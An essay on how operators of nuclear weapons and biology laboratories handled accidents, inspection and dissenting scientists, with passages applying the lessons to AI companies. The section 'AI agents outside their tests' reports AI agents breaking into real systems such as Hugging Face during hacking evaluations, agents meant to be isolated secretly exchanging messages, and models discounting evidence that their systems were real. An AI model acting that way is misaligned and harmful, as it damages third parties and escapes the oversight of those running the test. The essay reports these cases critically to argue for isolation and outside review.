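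Associated Universities, the consortium that ran Brookhaven, lost its contract over a leak that injured nobody. In January 1997 the laboratory found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in groundwater near a research reactor. The pool for the reactor's used fuel had been leaking six to nine gallons a day, perhaps for 12 years. Managers had agreed to install monitoring wells that would have caught the leak, then repeatedly put them off. The tritium didn't reach anyone's drinking water, but people on Long Island were furious, and the energy secretary, Federico Peña, ended the contract in May. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Department of Energy staff at Brookhaven shared the blame because they had not held the laboratory to its promises.

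At Rocky Flats, workers for Dow Chemical shaped plutonium inside gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Plutonium scraps can catch fire in air. In September 1957, a glovebox fire spread to the filters meant to keep plutonium out of the outside air, and some plutonium escaped. In May 1969, flammable shielding around the gloveboxes fueled another fire, which nearly burned through the roof. Neighbors learned how much plutonium had left the site only when independent scientists tested the soil.

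Rockwell took over the plant in 1975. In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it, though another federal agency owned it, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten charges in 1992.

The for-profit consortium that ran Los Alamos from 2006 had a near miss in August 2011. Technicians put eight plutonium rods side by side on a table to photograph them, and a few more could have started a chain reaction. The rules called for everyone to leave, because hands near plutonium reflect neutrons back into it, but a supervisor had the rods moved apart. According to Malone, nearly all the engineers responsible for preventing chain reactions then quit, believing that their managers put profit above safety. Officials in Washington noticed the departures, and in 2013 the laboratory's director halted plutonium work. Parts of the plutonium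 building stayed closed for nearly four years.

In February 2014 a drum packed at Los Alamos burst half a mile underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the national repository for waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. The packers had soaked up liquid with wheat-based cat litter instead of mineral litter, and it reacted with chemicals in the waste.

The worst accident happened at a site that a government ran directly, the Mayak plant in the Urals, which made plutonium for Soviet bombs. In September 1957 the cooling failed in a tank of liquid waste, which dried out and exploded. The fallout spread over an area where about 270,000 people lived. Soviet officials told hardly any of them what had happened and did not admit the accident publicly until 1989.

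Britain's Ministry of Defence ran Aldermaston directly in 1978, when tests found plutonium in the lungs of three women who worked in the site's laundry. The ministry stopped work in the plutonium buildings. An inquiry under Sir Edward Pochin, a radiation specialist, found that Aldermaston had too few radiation safety staff.

| Operator | Accident | Harm | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Los Alamos, 1945, 1946 and 1958 | Three deaths | The government, which covered UC's costs |
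| University consortium | Brookhaven, found in 1997 | Polluted groundwater | The government; the operator lost its contract |
| Company | Rocky Flats fires, 1957 and 1969 | Plutonium released; tens of millions of dollars of damage in 1969 | The government |
| Company | Rocky Flats waste crimes, 1980s | Illegal storage and discharge of waste | Rockwell, $18.5 million |
| Mixed consortium | Los Alamos plutonium facility, closed 2013 | Years of lost work | The government, up to $1.36 million a day |
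| Mixed consortium | Waste drum, 2014 | More than 20 workers exposed; repository closed for nearly three years | The government, about $2 billion; the consortium, $57 million |
| State | Mayak, 1957 | More than 10,000 people moved from their homes | The state and the residents; a compensation law came in 1993 |
| State | Aldermaston, 1978 | Workers inhaled plutonium | The Ministry of Defence |

Operators seldom paid much. Rockwell's fine was smaller than the bonuses it had earned at Rocky Flats. When neighbors of the plant settled a lawsuit against Dow and Rockwell for $375 million in 2016, the government reimbursed the companies. The Los Alamos consortium lost $57 million over the drum (Moss, 2018, *Two leading bidders for Los Alamos Lab contract have checkered safety records*), which was under 3% of the repository's reported cleanup bill (Santa Fe New Mexican, 2022). Officials also considered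 fining the consortium more than $500,000 for its criticality safety record, but decided against it.

The government punished universities even more lightly. Moss found that it largely waived several million dollars in safety fines against the University of California from 1996 to 2005 because the university was a nonprofit. According to NM Political Report, the government's main penalties are fines, withheld bonuses and, as a last resort, ending the contract.

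### Can anyone calculate a rate?

The table can't be used to rank the operators, because their sites did different work. Mayak and Aldermaston were both state-run, but Mayak contaminated a region and Aldermaston a few buildings. Mayak produced plutonium in bulk and stored the waste in tanks, while Aldermaston mainly worked on designs and warhead parts. Rocky Flats was also a factory, so its fires are weak evidence that Dow was more careless than UC.

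Counts adjusted for the amount of work would be fairer, but few exist. The closest is the Department of Energy's (DOE) review of criticality safety for 2016, which Malone describes. Los Alamos had three times as many violations of the industry's rules as the department's 23 other nuclear sites combined, and it was the only site that did "not meet expectations". These counts aren't adjusted for hours worked, and inspectors may have looked harder at Los Alamos after the shutdown. But the other sites included plants that handled large amounts of nuclear material, so the amount of work can't easily explain the gap.

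In NNSA's yearly ratings from 2006 to the end of its contract, the for-profit consortium averaged 90% for its nuclear missions and 61% for operations and infrastructure, which include safety, according to Moss. The consortium's managers seem to have been better at delivering what the sponsor ordered than at protecting the workers who made it. UC, a partner in the consortium throughout, had also had a poor safety record when it ran Los Alamos alone.

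Better comparisons between laboratories may now be harder to make, as Murray and Kaptur warned in their letter. The department removed its orders on safety reporting and incident reporting on 18 August, according to a list of rules in the contract for Fermilab, a DOE physics laboratory near Chicago. Without common definitions, a low injury count at one laboratory might reflect safer work or a narrower definition of injury.

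### Los Alamos under Triad

Triad, the nonprofit consortium, took over in 2018 with orders to change the laboratory's culture. GAO concluded in 2022 that Triad had improved how it analyzed hazards and reported problems, but had not fully learned from its predecessor's mistakes. In August 2020, a worker flooded part of the plutonium facility with a wet vacuum he had not learned to use, which delayed work on plutonium pits by three weeks. Defense Daily also lists several releases of radioactive material. But Triad also set up safety teams led by workers and let outside consultants examine its practices.

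GAO based its praise partly on imprecise evidence. The Los Alamos Study Group (2022), which campaigns against pit production, pointed out that NNSA's local office set its safety expectations for Triad, the contractor that runs Los Alamos, only "in general terms", without specific measures.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent agency that Congress created in 1988, keeps inspectors at Los Alamos. In 2025, its staff judged that the plutonium facility's safety controls were adequate overall, but that parts of Triad's analysis were not cautious enough or not fully justified (DNFSB, 2025).

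Fire is the most worrying problem. On 15 June 2026 staff at the Los Alamos plutonium facility left a furnace running unattended inside a glovebox, as their permit allowed, and returned to find smoke and then flames. The material in the furnace was not radioactive, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026). The federal safety board counted the fire as the fourth preventable one in a glovebox since 2023. Horwath's *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (2026) reports that most gloveboxes in the building still lack the automatic fire suppression they are supposed to have. The hazard has been known at least since the first big fire at Rocky Flats, nearly 70 years ago.

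Other lapses were small. In May 2026, workers on a training exercise found that one glovebox held containers totaling 6.62 liters, above the limit of 6.6, and that one container was well over its own limit. The breach had lasted about two months because earlier inspections had missed some containers, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026). Another DNFSB report from that month describes workers who blocked a ventilation duct without telling the operations center. The center's staff found out the next day and declared a violation. Nobody was hurt in either case, and the laboratory's own staff found both mistakes, which is roughly how a safety system should work.

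Triad is also under growing pressure to produce. Defense Daily reported that Triad had begun moving the plutonium facility to round-the-clock work. Yet by May 2026 the NNSA office that oversees Triad had only about three-quarters of the staff it needed and expected to lose more, including people who work on safety. NNSA had calculated the office's staffing needs before the pace of work rose.

Some of the pressure comes from NNSA itself. In August 2025 its acting head told a team working on pit production to look at reducing safety requirements and reconsidering the controls on criticality. Some of those controls may well be wasteful, as the National Research Council had found with some of NNSA's other rules. But NNSA was choosing which precautions to relax while also setting the production target, and a different operator would have faced the same instructions.

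### Inspectors who depend on the people they inspect

The safety board is meant to guard against this. It can't fine anyone or close a building, but it can make public recommendations that the energy secretary has to answer. It therefore depends heavily on access, and the law entitles it to any information it considers necessary.

In July 2026 Patricia Lee, the one remaining member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, told Congress that the Department of Energy had refused eight requests for access in six months. The board called the problems "the most significant in its history" (DNFSB, 2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration stopped letting the board's staff listen to a regular call on which its sites discuss safety lessons. It also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at the Pantex warhead plant. Officials replied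 that some of the documents were for internal use, that others concerned decisions they had not yet made, and that some meetings were mostly about buildings outside the board's authority. These reasons might justify withholding a few pages, but they are much less convincing for a safety call that the board had followed for years.

The board should have five members, but since January 2025 it has had too few to make some formal decisions. In the summer of 2026 it stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with DOE to check them for sensitive material, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Some findings have come out since, including a September staff report on two near misses at the waste repository in August (ExchangeMonitor, *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says*, 2026). But in late November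 the board still lacked full access to the nuclear site in Nevada, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

DOE has too few inspectors of its own to compensate. GAO found that 45% of posts in DOE's cleanup office, which is responsible for the repository, were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2025. All the posts for on-site safety representatives at the field office that oversees the repository were vacant, and Los Alamos had one representative left (Government Executive, 2026).

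New Mexico has more leverage, because the repository needs a state permit. On 4 December 2026 the state moved to revoke that permit unless DOE commits to dealing with 2,600 deteriorating drums of waste at Los Alamos, which lie in the path of possible wildfires. ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026) reports that the state also ordered the drums removed by the end of 2031 and threatened fines of $5,000 a day. Those fines would total about $1.8 million a year, which is trivial beside the laboratory's budget, so losing the permit is the greater threat. Federal officials say the drums are protected, and a contractor reports that shipments more than doubled over the past year.

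In Britain, a company proved easier to inspect than a ministry. The law exempts the Crown from prosecution, so courts can't try a government department for safety offenses. After a contractor took over Aldermaston, the civil nuclear inspectorate licensed the site in 1997. Courts later fined the operating company £200,000 for an explosives fire in 2010 and £1 million for an electrical accident in 2017. The fines were modest, but courts could not have imposed them on the ministry in 1978.

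### A check from biology

Laboratories that study dangerous germs also have different kinds of owner, and their accidents point to much the same problems.

In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning equipment, and tests suggested that three others had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. Federal rules required the university to report both events to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but it did not. A small campaign group found out through a public records request. In 2007 the CDC suspended the university's work with the most dangerous germs. Texas A&M, whose university system now helps run Los Alamos, later paid a $1 million fine.

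The 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in England began at Pirbright, where a state-backed research institute and Merial, a vaccine company, shared a site and its drains. Investigators thought live virus had probably leaked from old pipes, most likely after vaccine production. The institute, the company and the government all knew the pipes needed work, but had not agreed who would pay. The outbreak cost the British government about £47 million and farmers more than £100 million. The ministry that licensed the site was a poor choice of regulator because it was also one of the institute's main customers.

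In 2014 one CDC laboratory sent anthrax samples to two others without properly checking that the bacteria were dead. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, but nobody fell ill. Because the CDC helps enforce the rules for such germs, inspectors from the Department of Agriculture had to investigate it.

A university, a shared site and a government agency each failed in these cases, and other types of owner could fail in the same ways. Texas A&M kept quiet either because it expected trouble if it spoke up or because nobody insisted on a report. At Pirbright, too many organisations shared responsibility for one pipe, which is a risk at any shared laboratory.

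### Stopping work and admitting mistakes

Stopping work early causes the least disruption. DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026* (2026) records that workers removing an old tool from a glovebox that month found stray fragments of plutonium from an earlier accident. They paused, called the facility's operations staff and put the fragments in a strong container, and the inspectors approved. In 2011, by contrast, a senior official let people go on working near the plutonium rods, and the laboratory eventually lost years of production.

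A director can also shut down more work than necessary, as happened at Los Alamos in 2004. Such shutdowns are less likely when workers can halt their own tasks without asking permission and managers don't hold the delay against them.

If a site punishes people for admitting mistakes, they will report fewer mistakes but make just as many. Financial incentives can also discourage managers from admitting problems. According to Moss, a 2016 audit found that managers at Los Alamos had failed to deal with 73% of nearly 200 serious environmental, health and safety problems, and had marked almost half of them as resolved. The audit does not prove that bonuses were the reason, but an operator whose fee depends on its yearly rating has an obvious interest in keeping its list of open problems short.

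Punishment is still appropriate when an institution hides what happened. Texas A&M was fined for failing to report infections as well as for the infections themselves, and Rockwell was convicted of crimes. It is hard to be lenient with a technician who reports a spill while punishing a manager who conceals one. An outside inspector with full access is better placed to tell the two cases apart than the operator or its sponsor.

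### AI agents outside their tests

In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The largest case came in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated and found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages. Anthropic disclosed four other break-ins by its models, and Meta and Google confirmed cases of their own. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

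The causes resemble those of the early deaths at Los Alamos. Slotin's safety depended on a steady hand, and the safety of these tests depended on correct settings and on the models staying within limits. After 1946 the laboratory relied on distance, which protects people even when somebody makes a mistake. The equivalent for AI is to test dangerous abilities on machines with no physical route to the internet, so that a wrong setting can't let anything out. Isolating the machines makes tests slower and less realistic, and companies in a hurry to release a model will be tempted to skip this precaution.

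AI agents can do a great deal of damage before a person reads the logs, so a company also needs automatic cut-offs and staff with the authority to halt a test. Nobody was watching the furnace at Los Alamos, and most gloveboxes like the one it was in had no system to put out a fire.

Unlike Texas A&M in 2006, the companies disclosed their incidents. Whether they continue to do so may depend on the consequences. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack, alleging that weak safeguards had made it foreseeable. DOE covered Dow's losses, but an AI company has no sponsor to cover its own, so it has a stronger financial reason than the nuclear contractors had both to prevent accidents and to conceal them.

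Outside review of AI companies has barely begun. In October 2026 METR published its assessment of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. That reason for safety would weaken if the models became more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

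METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR sees only what a company agrees to show. The nuclear safety board has a legal right to comparable material from DOE but is still struggling to get it.

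## Open debate and dissent inside secret laboratories

The University of California's defenders accepted that weapons laboratories had to keep secrets from outsiders, but claimed that a university would still let scientists argue freely inside the laboratory and give Washington honest advice. A laboratory can allow internal debate without allowing honest advice to the government, because a director who enjoys technical arguments with colleagues may still punish one who takes an argument to the White House.

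### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's colloquium

General Groves wanted everyone in the Manhattan Project to know only what their own job required. Oppenheimer relaxed this compartmentalization at Los Alamos by holding a weekly colloquium, where scientists heard about progress and problems across the laboratory. Groves thought the meetings were a serious security risk, but Oppenheimer thought they kept up morale and let people help with problems outside their own specialty.

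In July 1944 Robert Oppenheimer had to tell his staff at Los Alamos that their planned plutonium bomb would not work. The bomb was designed to fire one piece of plutonium into another, but plutonium from reactors gave off so many stray neutrons that it would have blown itself apart too early. Within weeks he had reorganized the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. The work brought together specialists in explosives, metals and computing, who would have found it harder to cooperate if each had known only one part of the problem.

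Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, later described two harms of too much secrecy. Staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not know how easily enriched uranium could start a chain reaction, and they were storing it in dangerous amounts until he went there and explained. At Los Alamos, the soldiers who ran his calculating machines solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Feynman credited their new enthusiasm, though they had also found better ways of using the machines.

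UC deserves little credit for this openness, since its president did not know what the laboratory was making. The scientists brought the habit with them from many universities, and two of them, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, helped defeat a plan to put them all in uniform. But the colloquium also helped Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, learn more than his own job required.

### The Franck report

The University of Chicago ran the Metallurgical Laboratory, whose physicists had built the first reactor. By the spring of 1945 they had finished most of their work and had time to think about its consequences. James Franck, a refugee from Germany and a Nobel laureate, had joined on the understanding that he could put his views on the bomb's use to senior officials. Arthur Compton, the project's director at Chicago, supported a committee on the political questions, which Franck chaired.

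Franck and six colleagues signed their report in June 1945. They argued that secrecy would protect America's lead for only a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that countries needed to control the bomb together. They wanted the United States to first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

Compton delivered the Franck Report to the War Department with a note objecting that it ignored the lives a quick victory might save. A panel of Compton, Oppenheimer and two other physicists then saw no acceptable alternative to military use of the bomb. Leo Szilard, who had signed the report, collected about 70 signatures at Chicago for a petition to President Truman. Groves delayed the petition, and Truman probably never saw it. Oppenheimer would not let it circulate at Los Alamos.

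Universities ran the laboratories at both Chicago and Los Alamos, but scientists at Chicago had more freedom to debate the bomb's use. The director of Los Alamos encouraged argument about almost everything else. The difference probably came from the two directors and from how busy Los Alamos was in July 1945. Even the Chicago scientists could not make anyone answer the advice they sent to Washington.

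### Roy Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Four decades later, a dispute at Livermore tested UC's claim more directly. Scientists there were working on a laser that would use a nuclear explosion to fire beams of X-rays at enemy missiles, an early favorite in President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons design program, objected to what two colleagues were telling officials about the laser. They were Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory and led the development of the hydrogen bomb, and his protégé, Lowell Wood. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) describes the main claims and what Woodruff did about them.

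| Claim | Woodruff's objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 1983: Teller tells Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the laser is ready for engineering | Basic physics questions remain open | Woodruff drafts a letter but does not send it; he later meets Keyworth |
| December 1984: Teller tells the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that one laser the size of a desk could potentially shoot down all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | Woodruff drafts a letter but does not send it; he briefs Nitze for two hours and leaves nothing in writing |
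| April 1985: Wood tells the CIA's director, William Casey, that tests have reached certain levels of energy and efficiency | The tests had not reached them | Woodruff cannot get a meeting with Casey; Livermore later finds errors in the test results |

Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, stopped Woodruff's letters to Keyworth and Nitze by telling him he preferred that he not send them. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth, a physicist, knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". He objected to the Nitze letter because it discussed funding, which was supposed to go through the Department of Energy (DOE). These were reasonable points about procedure, but stopping the letters left Teller's written claims on file with no written reply.

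Woodruff resigned as head of the program in October 1985. In April 1987 he sent a grievance to UC's president, David Gardner, saying that after he resigned, Batzel had downgraded him to an entry-level analyst and barred him from work that would make him visible. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) describes UC's response. James Kane, its liaison with the laboratories, looked into the technical dispute and called it "a valid difference of opinion". A UC personnel official suggested in a memo that the university get Woodruff to make his complaint so bureaucratic that it "wouldn't sell" on the television program *60 Minutes*.

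DOE asked a former president of Sandia and a former director of Livermore to investigate. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken only for themselves, and that Batzel had acted within his authority. In October 1987 a group of scientists opposed to SDI published the grievance and the memo, which someone had mailed to them. By December Woodruff had a senior job again, as head of Livermore's work on verifying arms treaties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1987).

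GAO published its review the next June and gave Woodruff only limited support. Most of the claims he criticized were similar to claims in Livermore's official briefings, including some of Woodruff's own. In his first unsent letter, he had wanted to replace Teller's "essentially quantitative agreement" between tests and predictions with "solid qualitative agreement". But two weeks later he told Keyworth that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement".

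Woodruff's case was stronger on other points. GAO found no official estimate of when Livermore could build the most powerful version of the laser, which Teller had suggested might take only a few years. Woodruff's successor agreed with him that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not in 1988. Batzel himself told Congress in 1986 that no data supported the claim about the desk-sized weapon. Livermore never produced a working weapon.

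GAO did not try to decide who was right about the laser, nor did it examine how Livermore had treated Woodruff. *UC Berkeley* (Hardman 2016), an essay hostile to the university, reports that five of the eight scientists GAO interviewed later said the agency had misrepresented them, and that one of GAO's investigators took a better-paid job at Livermore. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, GAO refused to retract the report and said it had checked that its account of the interviews was accurate. GAO had also discussed its results with Woodruff, who generally agreed with the information in them.

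In March 1989 a House subcommittee opened its own inquiry. Its chairman, John Dingell, accused UC's lawyers of obstructing the inquiry, partly by questioning witnesses before his staff could. Woodruff left in 1990 for Los Alamos, which UC also ran.

### Did UC protect its critics?

Both sides cited the case in Physics and Society (1989), a newsletter of the American Physical Society. Paul Brown, who led Livermore's arms control office, recalled that Woodruff had once told the Washington Post that he disagreed with the Reagan administration about Soviet compliance with a test treaty. The energy secretary called him at 5:30 in the morning to ask how he dared. Woodruff replied that he worked for the University of California, and by his account the secretary apologized.

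Brown's best example was Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who thought the country could maintain its warheads with far less nuclear testing than his managers wanted. In 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore to let him study the question. The director gave him the time and information, and the weapons program published a separate report that reached different conclusions. Brown doubted that this would have happened elsewhere in the defense world. Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck report and later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, also thought that the military or a company would have silenced such critics.

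According to Clemmitt, in *U. Of California Debates Its Role In Managing Federal Weapons Labs*, Walter Kohn, who sat on the faculty committee that recommended leaving the laboratories, said that nobody had documented more open discussion at UC's laboratories than at others. Jose Fulco, a UC physicist, said he knew of only a handful of strong dissenters among more than 2,000 scientists and engineers. Deborah Blum, a reporter who covered the story, pointed out that Gardner had never agreed to meet Woodruff.

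Kohn was right about the evidence. Brown and Seaborg were guessing how other operators would have behaved, and Brown worked for the laboratory he was defending. Woodruff's employment by UC seems to have protected him from the energy secretary, but it gave him much less protection from Batzel, who also worked for UC. Academic freedom also helped Teller, who could write to anyone as an individual scientist. Woodruff, who was responsible for the program, needed his director's approval to correct him. As a remedy, Brown suggested that other scientists at the laboratory review claims that might affect national policy. Such a review would have given Nitze a better basis for judgment than two rival opinions.

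UC's record with staff who reported misconduct was worse. In November 2002 Los Alamos fired Glenn Walp, an investigator, shortly after he and a colleague publicly accused the lab of mismanagement. UC paid him $930,000 to settle, according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos whistleblower wins large settlement* (2003). It paid another $990,000 to settle with Michelle Doggett, a Livermore employee who had reported that staff were charging costs to the wrong accounts. Livermore thanked her for reporting the problem (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2003). In a third case, DOE did not issue its first decision on a 1994 complaint against Livermore until 2002 (Department of Energy, *Decision and Order*, 2002).

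Being a public university gave UC a legal advantage over its critics. Two computer scientists claimed that Livermore had forced them out for raising safety concerns about its fusion laser. Physics Today's *State supreme court dismisses LLNL whistleblower lawsuit* (2008) reports that they could not sue for damages because UC itself had already considered their retaliation complaint. California's legislature loosened this rule in 2010, after UC had stopped running the laboratories alone.

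### James Doyle's article

By 2013 the for-profit consortium that included UC and Bechtel was running Los Alamos. James Doyle, a political scientist who had worked there for 17 years, wrote an article in his spare time for the London journal *Survival* that called nuclear deterrence a myth and argued for abolishing nuclear weapons. He was fired after it was published, and the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014) reconstructs the events.

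The laboratory's rules did not require Doyle to submit private work for a security review, but he submitted his article anyway, and the reviewers cleared it. A senior manager told him to balance it with arguments for nuclear weapons. Days after publication, a scientist in the weapons program and a House Armed Services Committee staff member reportedly complained that the article contained secrets. Three trained reviewers found none, but the laboratory's chief classification officer overruled them. Security staff then erased drafts from Doyle's home computer. The laboratory suspended his clearance for a month because he had at first refused to hand over the computer.

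Doyle complained to the laboratory, DOE and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and lost each time. An internal review concluded that everyone had acted in good faith, though it called the confusion over the rules "unacceptable". DOE's classification office and the State Department agreed that the article contained classified material. Los Alamos dismissed him in July 2014, a day after a reporter asked NNSA about the case, and told him he was part of a round of layoffs.

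That explanation is possible, since his former supervisor said it had become hard to find money for his kind of work. But nobody asked *Survival* to withdraw the article, which is odd if officials believed it contained secrets. Retaliation seems more likely, although Doyle never proved it.

The contrast between Kidder and Doyle is weaker evidence for university management than it looks, because Congress's role differed in the two cases. Six members of Congress had asked for Kidder's report, while Doyle's article annoyed at least one congressional committee employee at a time when Los Alamos wanted money for a plutonium factory. UC was also a partner in the consortium, and Los Alamos had fired Walp while UC was still in sole charge.

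Dissenters at companies and government laboratories often did no better. Jim Stone, an engineer at Rocky Flats, warned Rockwell that its plan to mix toxic sludge with concrete would fail. The company laid him off in 1986, and he took his evidence to the FBI. In *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (1988), Richard Ruquist describes leaving a large SDI contractor because he had concluded that a missile defense in space was a mistake. Aldric Saucier, a government scientist, lost his job after accusing the SDI program of waste and of misleading the public, though he won a review of his case, according to the Bangor Daily News. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov lost his clearance in 1968 after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad.

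These cases show a common weakness. A scientist who needs a security clearance can lose their career without formally being fired, and the sponsor usually decides who keeps a clearance. The cases can't show which kind of operator silenced the most people, because they include only those that became public.

### Visitors, polygraphs and publication

Scientists in secret laboratories also need contact with outsiders, who can spot their mistakes and may want to join them. After the Wen Ho Lee affair in 1999, DOE restricted visits by foreign scientists and extended lie detector tests to thousands of laboratory employees. According to Pelfrey, UC's president, Richard Atkinson, feared that good scientists would leave, and his advisory council argued that the tests would implicate innocent people.

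The National Academies later quantified that objection. In their example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees, so only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. A test that failed only about 40 innocent employees would miss eight of the 10 spies. DOE eventually narrowed its testing program.

The evidence did not justify the restrictions on foreign visitors either, because Lee was an American citizen and a longtime employee. AIP's *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999) reports that even the Rudman panel, which had attacked the laboratories' security, called some foreign visitors "all but irreplaceable". UC therefore had reasons to object beyond defending academic habits.

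In 2002, a commission of 19 experts reported on the effects of the new rules. Witkowsky's *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* explains that the rules were harming even laboratories that did no secret work. The commission found no scientist who thought secrets unimportant and no security official who thought scientists should avoid outside colleagues, but the two groups disagreed about what needed protecting. The commission recommended spending the most effort on the most dangerous information and making each laboratory's director responsible for both science and security.

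University of California campuses generally refuse research contracts that let a sponsor veto publication. The university's weapons laboratories could not follow this rule, because American law treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. A 1985 order by President Reagan left basic research unrestricted unless the government classified it, which made it fairly clear to scientists what was restricted. The Department of Energy made this less clear by using a vague category of "sensitive unclassified" information. The commission wanted officials either to classify such material or to protect it under laws with clear definitions.

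### Talking about a model without releasing it

AI companies decide for themselves what to keep secret. They publish test results and safety frameworks for their frontier models but usually withhold the weights, the training data and most details of their training methods. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted even the model's size, citing competition and safety. A researcher whose employer calls an embarrassing test result a trade secret usually cannot appeal to officials outside the company, as Doyle could outside his laboratory.

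Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking for the right to criticize their employers and for an anonymous way to warn boards, regulators and independent experts.

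California's SB 53 now protects employees who work on the most serious risks when they report those risks to managers or the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But it does not specifically protect disclosures to journalists, and Woodruff got a senior job back only after his complaint became public. The law might not cover a complaint like his, because he was objecting to exaggerated claims about a technology's power rather than reporting a public danger.

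Open discussion is in one respect less risky at an AI company than it was at Los Alamos, because nobody can memorize a terabyte of weights the way Fuchs could memorize a bomb design. A company can lock up the weights and still let its staff argue about how the model behaves. It has more reason to compartmentalize training methods, which are more like bomb designs because a few clever ideas may fit on a page. Its safety staff still need access across compartments, or they could miss hazards for lack of information, as workers at Oak Ridge did.

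Outsiders can also learn a great deal about a model without getting a copy of it:

| What the company shares | What outsiders can do with it | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and accounts of failures | Question the company's claims | No, but nobody can run the model with them |
| Supervised access to the model | Repeat the tests and try new ones | Yes, by ending access |
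| Training methods | Check the research, or build a rival model | No |
| Weights | Study, run or alter the model without permission | No |

Only releasing a model's weights makes every researcher fully independent of the company, which is an advantage when the company has something to hide, but it also gives the model to everyone else. If a model is too dangerous to release, the law could give outside testers a right to supervised access, and the company could publish most of what they find. GAO did something similar with the X-ray laser. It gave a congressman the secret details in a private briefing, then published a report that replaced the classified facts with general descriptions in brackets. Readers could follow the dispute between Woodruff and Teller without learning how to build the weapon.

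## Who withstood political pressure

Pressure on a laboratory can come from the sponsor, which controls the money; from Congress, which can change the law behind the contract; from students and professors; or from companies with something to gain or lose. An operator may resist one of these and give way to another. The University of California (UC) renewed its weapons contracts in 1990 although nearly two-thirds of the professors who voted wanted the university to withdraw, but it could not ignore an act of Congress. Objections from their own students led MIT and Stanford each to give up a laboratory that the Pentagon was content with.

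Companies could resist political pressure by leaving. DuPont left Hanford and AT&T left Sandia when the work no longer suited them, and the government could do little to stop them.

### UC loses its friends in Washington

For decades UC's best protection was its allies in Congress, who kept money flowing to the laboratories. In Pelfrey's account, that money gave the laboratories their independence. The Wen Ho Lee case weakened this protection and put pressure on both UC and its sponsor, the Department of Energy (DOE). On 22 June 1999 four Senate committees held a joint hearing on the Rudman report, and more than a third of all senators took part, according to AIP's *Big Changes in Store for DOE Weapons Labs* (1999). Rudman told them that the DOE had ignored more than 100 reports in 20 years and had once taken 35 months to fix a lock guarding nuclear information. The energy secretary, Bill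 Richardson, opposed a separate weapons agency and offered a new undersecretary instead. Congress created the agency anyway, though Richardson managed to keep it inside the DOE.

Richardson, who was rumored to want the vice presidency, also demanded that UC discipline three people. They were among 19 at DOE and Los Alamos whom the department's inspector general had named as sharing responsibility for mishandling the Lee case. Richardson wanted the laboratory's director, John Browne, to fire a list of employees that included a former director, Siegfried Hecker. When Browne refused, Richardson proposed discussing it over breakfast at a restaurant in Santa Fe. He arrived with television and newspaper reporters and repeated the demand on camera, and Browne refused again.

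Browne could do this because DOE had no power to dismiss UC's employees. The university itself was less firm than Browne. Its president, Richard Atkinson, asked an independent panel to review the cases of the three employees whom the inspector general had cited. The panel doubted that they had seriously neglected their duties and recommended mild penalties. Atkinson did not fire them, but he imposed harsher penalties than the panel had recommended, ranging from letters of reprimand to limits on the jobs they could hold.

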